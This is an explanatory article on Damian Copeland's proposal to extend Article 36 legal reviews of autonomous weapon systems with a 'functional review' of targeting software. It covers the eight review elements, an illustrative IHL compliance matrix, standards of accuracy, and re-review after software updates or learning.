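# Damian Copeland's functional approach to the legal review of autonomous weapon systems

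## Why does Copeland think the usual weapons review is not enough?

Damian Copeland, a lawyer in the Australian Army, has proposed a method for states to determine whether an autonomous weapon system is lawful. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how these systems work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Sensors detect heat, shape, speed or some other signal, and the system applies force when the signal fits a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. Mines work this way, as do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, and some defensive systems that shoot down incoming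 missiles.

Copeland argues that the usual weapons review does not cover the rules that matter most once a weapon picks its own targets. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, includes a duty to check a new weapon's legality in advance. Since 2014 states have argued, in meetings under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, about whether autonomous weapons need new law, but Copeland's work concerns this existing duty. According to the Australian National University's profile *Damian Copeland*, he joined the Army's legal corps in 2006 and reviewed a range of new weapons for the Department of Defence.

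### What Article 36 requires

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other rule of international law that binds the state. Lawyers call this assessment a legal review.

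Because the article includes the words "some or all circumstances", a reviewer may approve a weapon for one use and rule out another. The reviewer judges only the weapon's normal or expected use, which is the use for which the state designed or acquired it. As the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) explains, the reviewer doesn't have to foresee every misuse, since soldiers could misuse almost any weapon.

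Article 36 does not prescribe a review procedure. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews, according to Russell Buchan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

A reviewer might apply two bodies of rules. The first, weapons law, prohibits or restricts weapons themselves. Some of its rules cover particular weapons, such as poison, chemical weapons and lasers designed to blind. Others apply to all weapons and prohibit any that are of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering or are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.

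Targeting law, which governs how armed forces carry out attacks, has three main principles. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan and launch an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to minimize civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

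Whether an attack meets these principles depends heavily on the situation. Buchan borrows an example of a soldier who hears rustling in dense woodland and fires blindly into it, which is probably an indiscriminate attack. But if the soldier is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence reports of an attack coming from those woods, the same fire is probably lawful. An official who examined the rifle beforehand could not have told the two cases apart, and this is the practical reason for keeping the two bodies of law separate. According to a US statement reproduced in *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), the government first evaluates whether a new weapon is unlawful in itself, and later reviews each specific operation that uses it.

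### The traditional review

In a 2024 post for Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series*, Copeland calls the usual procedure the "traditional" approach and identifies four broad steps in it, based on what is known of state practice.

The reviewer first decides whether the item needs a review, which depends on how the state defines a weapon, means or method of warfare. The reviewer then looks for a specific prohibition or restriction in the treaties and customary rules that bind the state. For example, a state that has joined the ban on anti-personnel mines doesn't need to review such a mine any further. If no specific rule settles the matter, the reviewer applies the general prohibitions on unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects. Finally, the reviewer can also consider national policy, since a government may want tighter limits on a weapon than the law imposes.

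*Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an earlier post by Lauren Sanders and Copeland (2020), gives much the same list, in which the reviewer first determines the weapon's normal or expected use. It also gives the three possible recommendations from a review: use of the weapon in armed conflict is unlawful, lawful, or lawful with restrictions on how the armed forces employ it. For example, in a 2022 article that Buchan quotes, Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Sanders suggest that a reviewer might advise against firing mortars and artillery at targets among civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk of collateral damage.

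None of the four steps normally requires the reviewer to assess how distinction, proportionality and precautions would apply to particular attacks. Copeland does not treat this as an oversight, because a traditional review establishes that a weapon is lawful and can be used lawfully. Commanders and operators are responsible for what happens after that.

### The argument

Copeland's case against relying on this procedure for autonomous weapons can be reconstructed in five lines:

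1. A traditional review leaves targeting law to the weapon's users, because the reviewer presumes that a human operator will comply with it.
2. The presumption makes sense only where a human operator performs the tasks that targeting law governs.
3. An autonomous weapon system performs some of those tasks itself.
4. Article 36 requires the state to determine whether the weapon's normal or expected use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.
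5. Therefore the review of an autonomous weapon system must test whether it can perform those tasks in compliance with targeting law.

Soldiers have often broken the law, but the usual review can presume a law-abiding operator because other legal safeguards cover the operator's conduct. Sanders and Copeland point out that operators are accountable under international law, and the Protocol separately requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. A reviewer can therefore leave the choice of target to them, but not to software, which has no legal adviser and cannot be tried in court. Copeland told Australian Defence Magazine in 2025 that the legal risk with human-operated weapons usually lies in the operation, but becomes inherent in the system as AI takes over targeting or engagement.

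Sanders and Copeland illustrate the difference by imagining two reviews of a heavy machine gun. In the first, a soldier fires the gun. The reviewer confirms that it is a weapon, establishes its normal use, and checks the gun and its ammunition against specific bans, such as customary law's ban on bullets that expand in the body. The reviewer then applies the general prohibitions, asking whether the gun causes unnecessary suffering and whether a gunner can direct its fire at a specific military objective. With ordinary ammunition and no special national policy, the gun should pass, and the review ends there. The reviewer has not considered the rules that the gunner is responsible for following. These include distinction between civilians and combatants, precautions in attack, the duty of constant care for civilians, the ban on denying quarter, and the protection of an enemy who is *hors de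 combat* (out of the fight through wounds, sickness or surrender).

In the second review, the same gun is the weapons component of an autonomous system built to defend itself. The reviewer's findings about the barrel and bullets still hold, but there is no gunner. When a figure approaches, the system's sensors and software determine whether the gun fires, so the reviewer must now assess in detail every rule that the first review left out. Sanders and Copeland's reason is that the people who deploy the system have it perform this function on their behalf, and they and their state must still meet their obligations.

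Even if the system only defends itself, its fire must satisfy the rules on attacks, because the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". Protecting surrendering soldiers is also a realistic concern. The ICRC observes that a soldier who lays down a weapon to raise both hands may look similar in sensor data to a soldier about to shoulder one. The law permits an attack only on the second soldier.

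Tests of such a gun are unlikely to produce a simple pass or fail. Buchan describes an uncrewed vehicle with a mounted machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but does far worse at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. A reviewer would have to test the targeting function, not only the gun, to discover this and tell commanders the conditions in which they may deploy the vehicle.

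The argument also applies to weapons without sophisticated AI, although most interest in the argument concerns such AI. Sanders and Copeland expect early autonomous systems to be existing weapons to which designers have added either AI or "deterministic programming", meaning fixed rules that give the same output for the same input. A weapon needs the extra scrutiny when it takes over a task that targeting law governs. A vehicle's ability to drive itself raises the issue only to the extent that it enables or restricts the autonomous use of the vehicle's weapon.

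### How far the argument reaches

The premise most open to challenge is that the system "performs" targeting tasks. The ICRC insists that machines carry out technical processes, while humans always make the decision to attack and human commanders bear the legal duties. If so, one could argue that whoever activates the system is still responsible for complying with targeting law, and that the traditional review can continue to leave compliance to them.

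The ICRC's own analysis shows why this is too hasty. The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the object or person it will strike, and probably will not know when or where the strike will come. That person must therefore judge in advance every strike the system might make in the area and period in which it is active. To do that, a commander needs to know how the system behaves in similar conditions. A commander in the field cannot easily find this out, so somebody has to test the system beforehand. The argument therefore holds on a more careful reading of its third line, which is that people keep the legal duty but now rely on a machine to perform part of it. The review has to establish whether they can rely on it.

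The ICRC's 2006 guide, which Sanders and Copeland treat as the standard account of the traditional review, covers some targeting law. It includes the proportionality rule among the rules a reviewer must consider, and says that rules commanders usually apply case by case also matter to a review, as far as the weapon's characteristics, expected use and foreseeable effects allow. Its example is a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which would be hard to use lawfully against targets in a concentration of civilians. Copeland claims only that traditional reviewers' analysis does not "normally extend" to targeting law, which seems fair. In the guide's example, the reviewer attaches a condition to the approval and trusts a person to apply it. With an autonomous weapon, that condition offers little protection unless designers have built it into the system or the user can make sure it will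 hold for as long as the system is active.

A related doubt is that the third step of the traditional review already covers the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. On the ICRC's reading, an autonomous weapon satisfies that ban only if its users can employ it lawfully in all normal or expected circumstances of use, and the reliability and accuracy of its target selection are critical. In a later position paper, the ICRC (2026) adds that a system may be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning can change how it functions after activation. A reviewer who took the ICRC's view would have to test target selection even without Copeland's extra step. For distinction, then, the disagreement may only be about where in the review the testing belongs. The ban less clearly covers the duties to cancel an attack when circumstances change and to choose, among several possible targets, the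 one that endangers civilians least. Those duties concern the conduct of an attack, and a weapon that hits exactly what its user intends can still be used in breach of them.

### From the 2017 article to the book

Copeland arrived at this position over several years. He published a chapter on the legal review of new technology weapons in 2014 and an article with Luke Reynolds, *How to Avoid 'Summoning the Demon'*, in 2017. According to a later summary by Sanders and Copeland, the 2017 article suggested testing in stages. Reviewers would start with the computer code, then move to virtual and then physical trials, assessing each task that humanitarian law governs in each scenario of use. If a weakness appeared early, developers could correct it, or the state could require a human to make the decision in question.

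That proposal concerned testing, while the 2020 post gave more of the legal reasoning, including the points about the presumed lawful operator and the machine gun. It also set out six questions for a state to answer, including which components need review and what standard of compliance the machine must meet. The 2022 article with Liivoja and Sanders, in the *Journal of Conflict and Security Law*, discussed the use of weapons reviews to address concerns about autonomous weapons more widely.

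In his doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, Copeland examines how states party to the Protocol can fulfil their Article 36 obligation when the weapon is autonomous. The abstract begins with a March 2021 UN report on the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The abstract describes this as the first recorded use of an autonomous weapon system in armed conflict. That cannot be right under the ICRC's definition, which includes mines, but the legal argument does not depend on it.

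Copeland's 2023 doctoral thesis at the Australian National University concludes that the traditional review process is insufficient because it does not consider "in detail" the rules that regulate the use of force in armed conflict. Copeland proposes adding a "functional review" step, in which the reviewer analyses the targeting law that governs the system's functions, and extending the review process from the weapon's design through its years in service. The book *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Copeland, 2024) also finds the traditional approach insufficient, and proposes a review that covers both weapons law and the targeting rules that apply to a system's autonomous functions.

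## How does a functional review work?

In a functional review, the reviewer assesses whether an autonomous weapon system's software, including any AI, can perform targeting tasks in compliance with international humanitarian law. In the Articles of War post, Copeland limits this step to functions that targeting law governs. Software that identifies a vehicle in a video image therefore needs a functional review, but battery management software normally doesn't.

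Reviewers assess the legality of each function in each setting. A drone might identify tanks lawfully in open desert but fail to do so in a town, or identify them well everywhere but be unable to break off an attack in time. A single judgment on the drone as a whole would hide these differences.

In his thesis, Copeland proposes a functional review "in addition to" the traditional review, and a system has to pass both. Perfect target recognition would not make a drone lawful if its warhead contained poison. The functional review can come before the traditional steps, or after them when a state adds AI to an existing weapon, as with Sanders and Copeland's hypothetical machine gun.

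### Two meanings of "functional"

The ICRC also has a "functional" approach to autonomous weapons, which defines them as weapon systems with autonomy in their "critical functions", meaning the selection and attack of targets. Copeland's approach is instead a procedure for reviewing such systems.

Both approaches avoid grading the autonomy of a whole system. Hayir's *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* describes a popular scale from human-operated systems at level 1 to fully autonomous systems at level 4. The scale can mislead because the functions of one system may differ in autonomy. An aircraft might refuel without human help while an operator chooses every target, and a high grade for the aircraft would suggest a targeting problem that does not exist. Hayir also finds the ICRC's wording vague and argues that whether a function is "critical" should depend on its relevance to humanitarian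 law. That would bring the definition close to Copeland's way of choosing which functions to review.

### The eight elements

Copeland lists eight elements that a functional review may include, though each state can design its own process. This section uses the example of a drone from the 2020 post by Sanders and Copeland. The drone can distinguish a military objective to the required standard from 300 metres, but only from 30 metres if smoke or cloud obscures the object. Those two distances come from the post, and the other details are invented. In this example, an army wants the drone to find and strike armoured vehicles without an operator approving each strike.

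The reviewer first identifies the rules that govern each targeting function. This requires a description of what the software does at each point in an attack and a list of the state's legal obligations, which differ from state to state. When the drone identifies a vehicle, the rule of distinction applies. The rules on proportionality and precautions apply to its ability to detect nearby civilians and to abort an attack. If the crew climbs out to surrender, the drone must not attack them.

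The second element is the standard of compliance, which is how well the system must perform each function for its use to be lawful. In their example, Sanders and Copeland assume that someone has already set "the required standard" for the drone. To take a hypothetical figure, an army might require it to identify vehicles correctly in 98 of every 100 trials, but the army would have to justify that figure itself.

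The reviewer next establishes the operational context, including where the army means to use the drone, against what kind of enemy and in what weather. Much of this evidence has to come from commanders and planners, which is one reason Copeland says the review needs experts from several disciplines. Testers then build realistic scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation but stay within the drone's normal or expected use. For example, they don't need to test the drone against ships if the army will fly it only over land.

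For the fourth element, the reviewer obtains technical, functional and performance data. For the drone, these would include the limits of its sensors, the images developers used to train its software, and its error rate in each scenario. Buchan argues that reviewers must have a "good grasp" of the weapon, including its training and test results, but need not be technology experts. The manufacturer may hold much of this information. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), the lawyers Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja report that contracts and proprietary claims can prevent companies from sharing it with states. A state that buys a drone without securing access to the data may be unable to complete the review.

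The fifth element is a legal risk analysis of each function, given the system's intended use in the different contexts. Sanders and Copeland suggest using an "IHL matrix" (international humanitarian law matrix) for this. Each line covers a rule, and the reviewer records how well the system complies with it under different conditions, such as light, obscuration, distance and terrain. A small part of the drone's matrix might look like this, with only the distances in the first line taken from Sanders and Copeland:

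| Rule and task | Clear conditions | Smoke or cloud | Resulting limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction: identify a military objective | Meets the standard up to 300 m | Meets the standard up to 30 m | No strike from beyond these distances |
| Protection of those who surrender: recognise a crew giving up (invented) | Meets the standard up to 100 m | Fails at every distance | No strike on a stationary vehicle in smoke or cloud without human approval |
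| Precautions: abort if civilians approach (invented) | Meets the standard up to 200 m | Fails at every distance | In smoke or cloud, use only where there are no civilians |

The reviewer uses the matrix to turn test results into limits on use. Under the first line alone, the drone could strike through smoke from 30 metres, but the other two lines restrict such strikes much further. The reviewer has to read down each column because an attack must comply with every applicable rule. Engineers can also use the matrix during development to identify which shortfalls to work on. If they cannot fix a shortfall, the state can restrict the task or prohibit the system from performing it.

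The reviewer then determines what level of human control would ensure legality. An operator could approve every strike, supervise the drone with the power to stop it, or do neither in settings where the drone has tested well. An operator helps only if they can do better than the software. Someone who sees only the same smoky image from 300 metres may be just as likely as the software to mistake a truck for a tank. The evidence for this element should therefore include trials with operators under the time pressure they would face in combat.

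The seventh element is to confirm the lines of human responsibility. Sanders and Copeland observe in another post, *Holding Autonomy to Account* (Lieber Institute, 2021), that different people may design an algorithm, program it, train it, test it, deploy it and authorise its actions. The reviewer needs to know who answers for each of these, and whether the system keeps records good enough for an investigation. Sanders and Copeland also ask whether a commander who deploys a system in an environment where they know it cannot recognise civilians might be guilty of wilful killing, a war crime. They leave the question open, but the review makes it harder for a commander to claim ignorance later, since one who has read the drone's matrix should know what the drone does in smoke.

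Last, the reviewer identifies any problems of reliability, predictability and explainability that create legal risk. Roughly, these concern whether the drone performs consistently, whether its users can foresee what it will do, and whether anyone can find out why it did it. Explainability matters even when test results are good. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain a system's success in telling combatants from civilians, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". For example, the drone might have learned to recognise the test range instead of the vehicles on it. An enemy could also exploit its software. Buchan gives the example of altering a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. If experts cannot resolve such doubts, Buchan says the reviewer should limit the system to defensive use or predictable environments, or require direct human control.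 If these restrictions are not enough, the state cannot deploy it.

### How good is good enough?

The second element is the hardest, because the law does not specify how often a machine may be wrong. Sanders and Copeland look for a standard in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whom the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted over attacks on civilians during the siege of Sarajevo. In their 2020 post, they draw on the case for a "reasonable belief" test, which requires an attacker to reasonably believe that a person or object is a lawful target. In their 2021 post, they cite it as authority for a "reasonable military commander" test of whether an attack was disproportionate. They also list the signs that the tribunal considered relevant to civilian status. For people, these were clothing, activity, age and gender, and for objects they included movement, shape, colour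 and speed.

A designer could build a system to detect many of those signs, but that would not determine how accurate the system has to be. The reasonable belief test applies to one person's belief about one target, given the information available at the time. Counting mistakes does not measure whether such beliefs are reasonable. A gunner who fires at a truck with enemy markings in the middle of an enemy column may have had good grounds, even if the truck turns out to be full of refugees, while a soldier who fires at random may happen to hit a combatant.

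Another difficulty is that the same error rates can make the drone software's flags reliable in one place and unreliable in another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software correctly flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. In an area with 2,000 vehicles of each kind, it would flag 1,900 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so about 1% of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. In a city with 20 military vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones, it would flag 19 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so more than half of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. A commander could reasonably believe that a flagged vehicle is military only in the first area.

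This supports the view in the Lieber Institute post that the standard for distinction is likely to be higher in a complex city than in a remote, uninhabited area. It also means a reviewer should not use the same pass mark throughout the matrix. The conditions should include the expected mix of military and civilian objects, along with smoke and distance.

One alternative is to require the machine to do as well as a human. This would mean measuring how soldiers perform in the same situations, a comparison that Sanders and Copeland consider "challenging, if not impossible" because armed conflict is so varied and uncertain. The other option is for the state to set a performance standard directly and test the machine against it. No internationally recognised standard exists, so each state has to derive its own from its legal obligations.

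Two states could therefore test the same drone, get identical results and disagree about whether it is lawful. This is a weakness in the method, though not one unique to it. Reviewers of ordinary weapons already have to judge what counts as unnecessary suffering, which Sanders and Copeland describe as a matter of both science and art. A written threshold at least gives the state's other advisers something specific to dispute. The method also has reviewers set the standard before they obtain the performance data, which makes it harder to lower the standard to fit the results.

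A state may also want to hold machines to a stricter standard than reasonable belief. In 2020 Sanders and Copeland presented this as a choice a state might make on ethical grounds and as a matter of policy. A year later they wrote that a state may require it "as a matter of both policy and law". If the stricter standard is only policy, a drone that meets only the reasonable belief standard is still lawful, and a government could decide to use it.

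### Can anyone review proportionality in advance?

Tests may establish how well a drone identifies vehicles, but they cannot establish facts that nobody will know until the attack, such as how many civilians are near the target or how much destroying it would help the attacker at that moment. Buchan notes that commanders usually judge compliance with all three principles of targeting law because they know the situation on the battlefield.

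Buchan's solution is for the reviewer to attach conditions to the approval, which the armed forces then write into their rules of engagement or operating procedures. One of Buchan's examples is Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks people to their homes so that the military can attack them there. Buchan argues that the reviewer must warn commanders about the risk of excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate of that harm before any attack. The reviewer should also stress the need to consider precautions, such as waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a less destructive munition.

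These conditions suit Where's Daddy? because human operators decide whether and when to attack. Nobody makes that decision for the imagined drone after launch. A commander can check the forecast for cloud, but cannot know that a burning truck will fill the valley with smoke an hour later. The drone must therefore apply the 30-metre limit itself, so its software has to detect the smoke and measure the distance, and the reviewer must test these two additional functions. Sanders and Copeland make the general point that there must be "some kind of control mechanism" to handle such differences in performance.

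Copeland's best reply would be that the reviewer has to decide whether the system can perform its part of an attack lawfully in specified conditions, not whether a future attack will be proportionate. Engineers can test some of this, such as how reliably the drone detects people near a vehicle or how quickly it aborts when a bus comes into view. But the drone's sensors cannot measure military advantage, which depends on the commander's plan and can change while the drone is in the air.

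For that judgement the reviewer must rely on the sixth element, human control. The approval can require a commander to assess proportionality before launch, and can limit the area and length of the flight so that the assessment is still sound when the drone strikes. If the army needs the drone to roam for hours among civilians, those limits will not work, and the reviewer should not approve that use without further human control. The objection therefore limits what a reviewer can approve, but it does not defeat the functional review. On proportionality, the reviewer will often restrict the people who use the system rather than find that the system can make the assessment itself.

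Buchan and Copeland are closer here than they first appear. Buchan cites Copeland's post to support attaching conditions, and Buchan's example of a vehicle with a machine gun depends on tests of the vehicle's targeting. Copeland adds a way to find out which conditions a commander can enforce and which the system would have to enforce itself.

### Do policy and ethics belong in the review?

Copeland's functional step also allows a state to consider its national policy on autonomous weapons or AI, including policy on ethical risk. Buchan takes a narrower view, that Article 36 requires a legal review and not a review of the weapon's technical efficiency, ethics, policy or economics. On this view, a reviewer who objects to a drone because its software is hard to explain may be raising a concern outside the review that Article 36 requires.

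Copeland's wording addresses part of this criticism. The reviewer looks for the level of human control needed "to ensure legality", and for problems of explainability that "raise legal risk". If nobody can explain why the drone identifies vehicles correctly, the reviewer has less reason to trust that it will comply with the principle of distinction in a new place. That is a legal concern, unlike a general preference for explainable software. The same division between legal and non-legal concerns applies to human control, since states and scholars still dispute whether "meaningful human control" is a legal or an ethical requirement.

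New Zealand's review process goes further than Copeland's. In a 2024 post for Articles of War, Group Captain Tim Wood of the New Zealand Defence Force describes a four-stage review whose last stage covers policy and other non-legal matters, including the "dictates of the public conscience". That phrase comes from the Martens Clause, a provision in law-of-war treaties under which people remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the public conscience where the treaties contain no specific rule.

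Wood explains that the defence force gauges the public conscience partly through a working group on autonomous weapons, which includes academics, campaigners, pacifists and interested members of the public. The foreign ministry takes part, with support from defence officials, and members can comment on draft policy papers for the UN talks. Defence officials then apply what Wood calls "quasi-legal considerations" in weapons reviews, including the chance that a future treaty will ban the weapon.

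Buchan and Wood disagree about the law as well as procedure. Some lawyers read the Martens Clause as an independent obligation, so that a weapon could fail a review for offending the public conscience. Buchan argues that state practice does not support this reading, and that the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules. Wood acknowledges that the clause has no accepted interpretation, which makes it a weak basis for calling a weapon unlawful. The working group is also limited as evidence, because its members have a particular interest in the subject and Wood describes them commenting on national policy, not on individual weapons.

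A state can still put policy advice in the same report as legal advice. According to the Lieber Institute post by Goussac and Liivoja, states generally combine a legal review with separate technical, strategic, policy and ethical advice. If the review concludes that the normal or expected use is unlawful, that should override any advice in favour of the weapon. If the use is lawful, decision-makers can still reject the weapon for other reasons. A functional review can follow the same practice if the reviewer marks each limit as law or policy. The drone's 30-metre limit is a legal one if it marks the distance beyond which nobody could reasonably rely on the drone's identification of a target. If the army chose a stricter standard than the law requires, the limit is a policy one, and a later government could relax it without making the drone unlawful.

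## What happens when the software changes or the system learns?

A functional review covers only the version of a system that the testers examined. If engineers update the drone's software a month later, the distances in its matrix may be wrong. Copeland therefore proposes to extend the review from an autonomous weapon's first design to its retirement.

Sanders and Copeland accept that one review late in the acquisition process is enough for an ordinary weapon. A rifle that passes will be much the same ten years later, but software that selects targets may soon change.

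### Three stages of review

In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), Copeland divides the longer process into an informative, a determinative and a governance stage.

In the informative stage, lawyers tell the system's designers and developers what the state's legal obligations are. This produces requirements rather than a ruling on whether the system is lawful. An army might require, for example, that the drone recognise a surrendering crew from any distance at which it can fire. Engineers who know this at the start can choose a suitable camera. Otherwise, they may have to replace the camera and retrain the software later. Copeland's book also places an early self-assessment in this stage.

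Article 36 supports starting legal review early, since it applies to the "study" and "development" of a weapon as well as its purchase. Buchan reads "study" to include research that a company or university carries out for the state, though a review at that point can be less intensive. Article 36 is harder to apply when a company builds a system on its own initiative and offers it for sale, because the article binds states and not companies.

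In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (2026), Aurel Sari and Geraint Evans examine this problem in Britain, where companies drive much of the development of military AI. They warn that the Ministry of Defence could have to choose between an expensive redesign and using a system that may break the law. The law and ethics section of the ministry's main guidance on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. Sari and Evans want the ministry to work out what the law requires of these systems and tell companies early, which is similar to Copeland's informative stage.

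Early guidance is useful only if it is specific. An engineer cannot build a camera to the standard of "reasonable belief", so the state has to set its standard of compliance, at least provisionally, before it has a system to test.

In the determinative stage, a state decides whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in armed conflict. This stage includes testing, the traditional review and the functional review. A state that buys a finished drone abroad has missed the chance to influence its design, but must still complete this stage. As Buchan notes, the buyer cannot rely on the manufacturer's opinion or on another state's review.

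In the governance stage, the state monitors whether the system remains lawful in service. Copeland includes two procedures here, "environmental and operational certification" and "functional re-review". The first would approve a system for particular surroundings and types of operation. The imagined drone might be approved for open desert in clear weather but not for towns. The second repeats the functional review when something relevant changes, but need not reopen questions the change does not affect, such as whether the warhead is lawful.

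Copeland also connects this stage to Article 82 of the Protocol, the rule on legal advisers for commanders. An adviser in the field is often the first lawyer to hear that a unit wants to use a system in a new way. Buchan quotes the report of a 2023 expert meeting at which participants said that advisers need to know the conditions under which a reviewer approved a weapon. They can then tell whether a plan calls for another review or only for ordinary operational advice. In the drone's case, an adviser needs to have seen the matrix to make that judgment.

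### Which changes call for a re-review?

Sanders and Copeland divide changes by their significance. Lawyers in the field could assess small operational changes, building on the reviews done before the system entered service. More significant changes, such as the introduction of machine learning or an improvement in the AI's ability to reason about context, may need analysis at the strategic level of government.

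The amount of code that engineers alter is a poor guide to how significant a change is. Suppose the drone fires only when its software gives a target a confidence score of at least 98 out of 100. An engineer who lowers that threshold to 80 has changed one number, but the drone may now fire at many more civilian vehicles. A complete rewrite of the battery software, by contrast, might not affect any targeting function. In Buchan's similar examples, making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel doesn't call for a new review, but a new review is needed when a state takes software that passively defends its own networks and modifies it to pursue the enemy into enemy networks.

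Retraining on new data is harder to classify. The program's code may stay the same while the numerical weights it uses to interpret images change. Because the software uses many of the same weights to recognise different objects, training it on a new type of tank can also affect how it classifies buses. A reviewer therefore needs results from repeating the old tests on the new version, as well as evidence that it recognises the new tank. If the retrained software performs a task that targeting law governs, Copeland's reasoning implies that it needs at least a limited re-review.

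A new operating environment can call for a re-review even if nobody has changed the system. For example, the drone's flags become much less reliable in a city with few military vehicles. Sanders and Copeland expect reviews to continue through a weapon's life partly because it will process data unlike the data the state first used to assess it. A legal adviser can apply the existing limits if the matrix already covers the new conditions. Otherwise, someone has to test the drone in those conditions first.

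A system can also change by learning after deployment. No engineer chooses when this happens, and users may not notice it. Sanders and Copeland conclude that such a system needs ongoing legal review, which raises difficulties that an ordinary update does not.

### Tyres on tanks

At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks. An autonomous targeting system's sensors no longer recognise the tanks as military objectives, so the system needs new software. US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough discuss this scenario in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. They point to Ukraine, where each side quickly adapts to the other's innovations, and argue that forces may have to update such systems within hours.

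Army lawyers review every weapon before the Army fields it. If soldiers later modify the weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid, and the Army's National Security Law Division must review the weapon again. The tyre update may not meet this test. The system is still meant to destroy tanks, and if the update works, it will do so with the same munition. McKee and Colclough do not say when retraining on new enemy tactics should require a new review.

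Copeland's approach gives a clearer answer, because the update changes how the system distinguishes military objectives from civilian objects. The software might learn to treat a large shape covered in tyres as a tank, but farmers in many countries use old tyres to weigh down the plastic sheets over their animal feed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the new version finds 90 of every 100 disguised tanks, up from 20, but also mistakes 4 of every 100 farm objects for tanks, up from 1. The unit would see that the system had become much better at finding the enemy, while a reviewer would also see that it had become four times as likely to mistake a farm object for a tank.

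McKee and Colclough make three proposals for faster reviews:

- Lawyers in combat units could carry out preliminary reviews, with final approval moving up to senior lawyers as the weapon matures. In named combat operations, the Army could allow approval at lower levels.
- Headquarters could delegate some categories of review to commanders and legal staff in a theatre of war. In one version, headquarters would review the base system and the theatre would review modifications to it.
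- The National Security Law Division could set up a board to fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to screen and rank them.

The version in which headquarters reviews the base system is closest to the division of labour Sanders and Copeland proposed in 2020. These proposals concern who reviews a change and how quickly, while Copeland focuses more on what the reviewer must examine. The Army's reviews concentrate on weapons law, but its lawyers also consider restrictions on use, so they could ask about the farms. A faster review confined to weapons law could easily miss them.

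Moving the decision to the field also moves it away from technical experts. Buchan accepts that commanders can conduct legal reviews with their advisers, but doubts that they will always have the knowledge or access to experts needed to review a complex AI system. The best answer is to do most of the review work before the emergency. During the determinative stage, testers could assemble a standard set of trials, including some with civilian objects that resemble likely targets, and the state could set limits on the error rates it will accept. After an update, engineers could repeat the trials within hours, and a lawyer in the field could compare the results with the limits. If the error rates exceeded the limits, the update would go to central government.

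The lawyer also needs to be able to refuse the new version. The old software's failure to recognise disguised tanks is a military problem, but it does not itself endanger civilians. Until the new version passes, the unit can keep using the old one within its approved limits or have human operators identify the tanks.

Reviews of cyber weapons offer a precedent for this kind of speed. Attackers tailor cyber tools to a specific target, so the tools often need frequent changes. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), suggest borrowing the test in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations. That test calls for a new review after "significant changes", but not after "minor changes" that do not affect a tool's operational effects. Vestner and Borgesano acknowledge that the boundary is hard to draw in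 practice.

Vestner and Borgesano also recommend Germany's practice of reviewing cyber tools alongside operational planning, and suggest that review by the commander's military legal adviser may be enough. This works well for a tool built for one operation, because the reviewer knows the target, but less well for a drone that many units will use. Approving the tyre update for a strike on an empty plain does not show that another unit can use it among farms, so the approval should apply only to the conditions the lawyer considered.

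### Learning after deployment

Many systems that use machine learning stop learning before they enter service, but others could continue to learn on the battlefield. In a 2023 article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Tim McFarland and Zena Assaad examine whether states can lawfully review weapons that keep learning at intervals after deployment.

The practical case for periodic reviews is that without them, a reviewer would have to anticipate before deployment everything the weapon might encounter, how its software would change in response, and whether each resulting behaviour would be lawful. McFarland and Assaad think this may be technically impossible for all but the most tightly constrained systems. But periodic reviews conflict with the purpose of Article 36, which is to prevent unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield. If a drone learns a new way to identify targets on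 Monday and a lawyer examines it on Friday, it may have used that method in attacks for four days without review.

McFarland and Assaad propose that each review cover both the weapon's present behaviour and any behaviour it might reasonably adopt before the next review. Reviewers must be sufficiently certain that it will not adopt any other behaviour in the meantime. The schedule of reviews therefore depends on how much the weapon can learn, and designers will probably have to restrict its learning to make the schedule workable.

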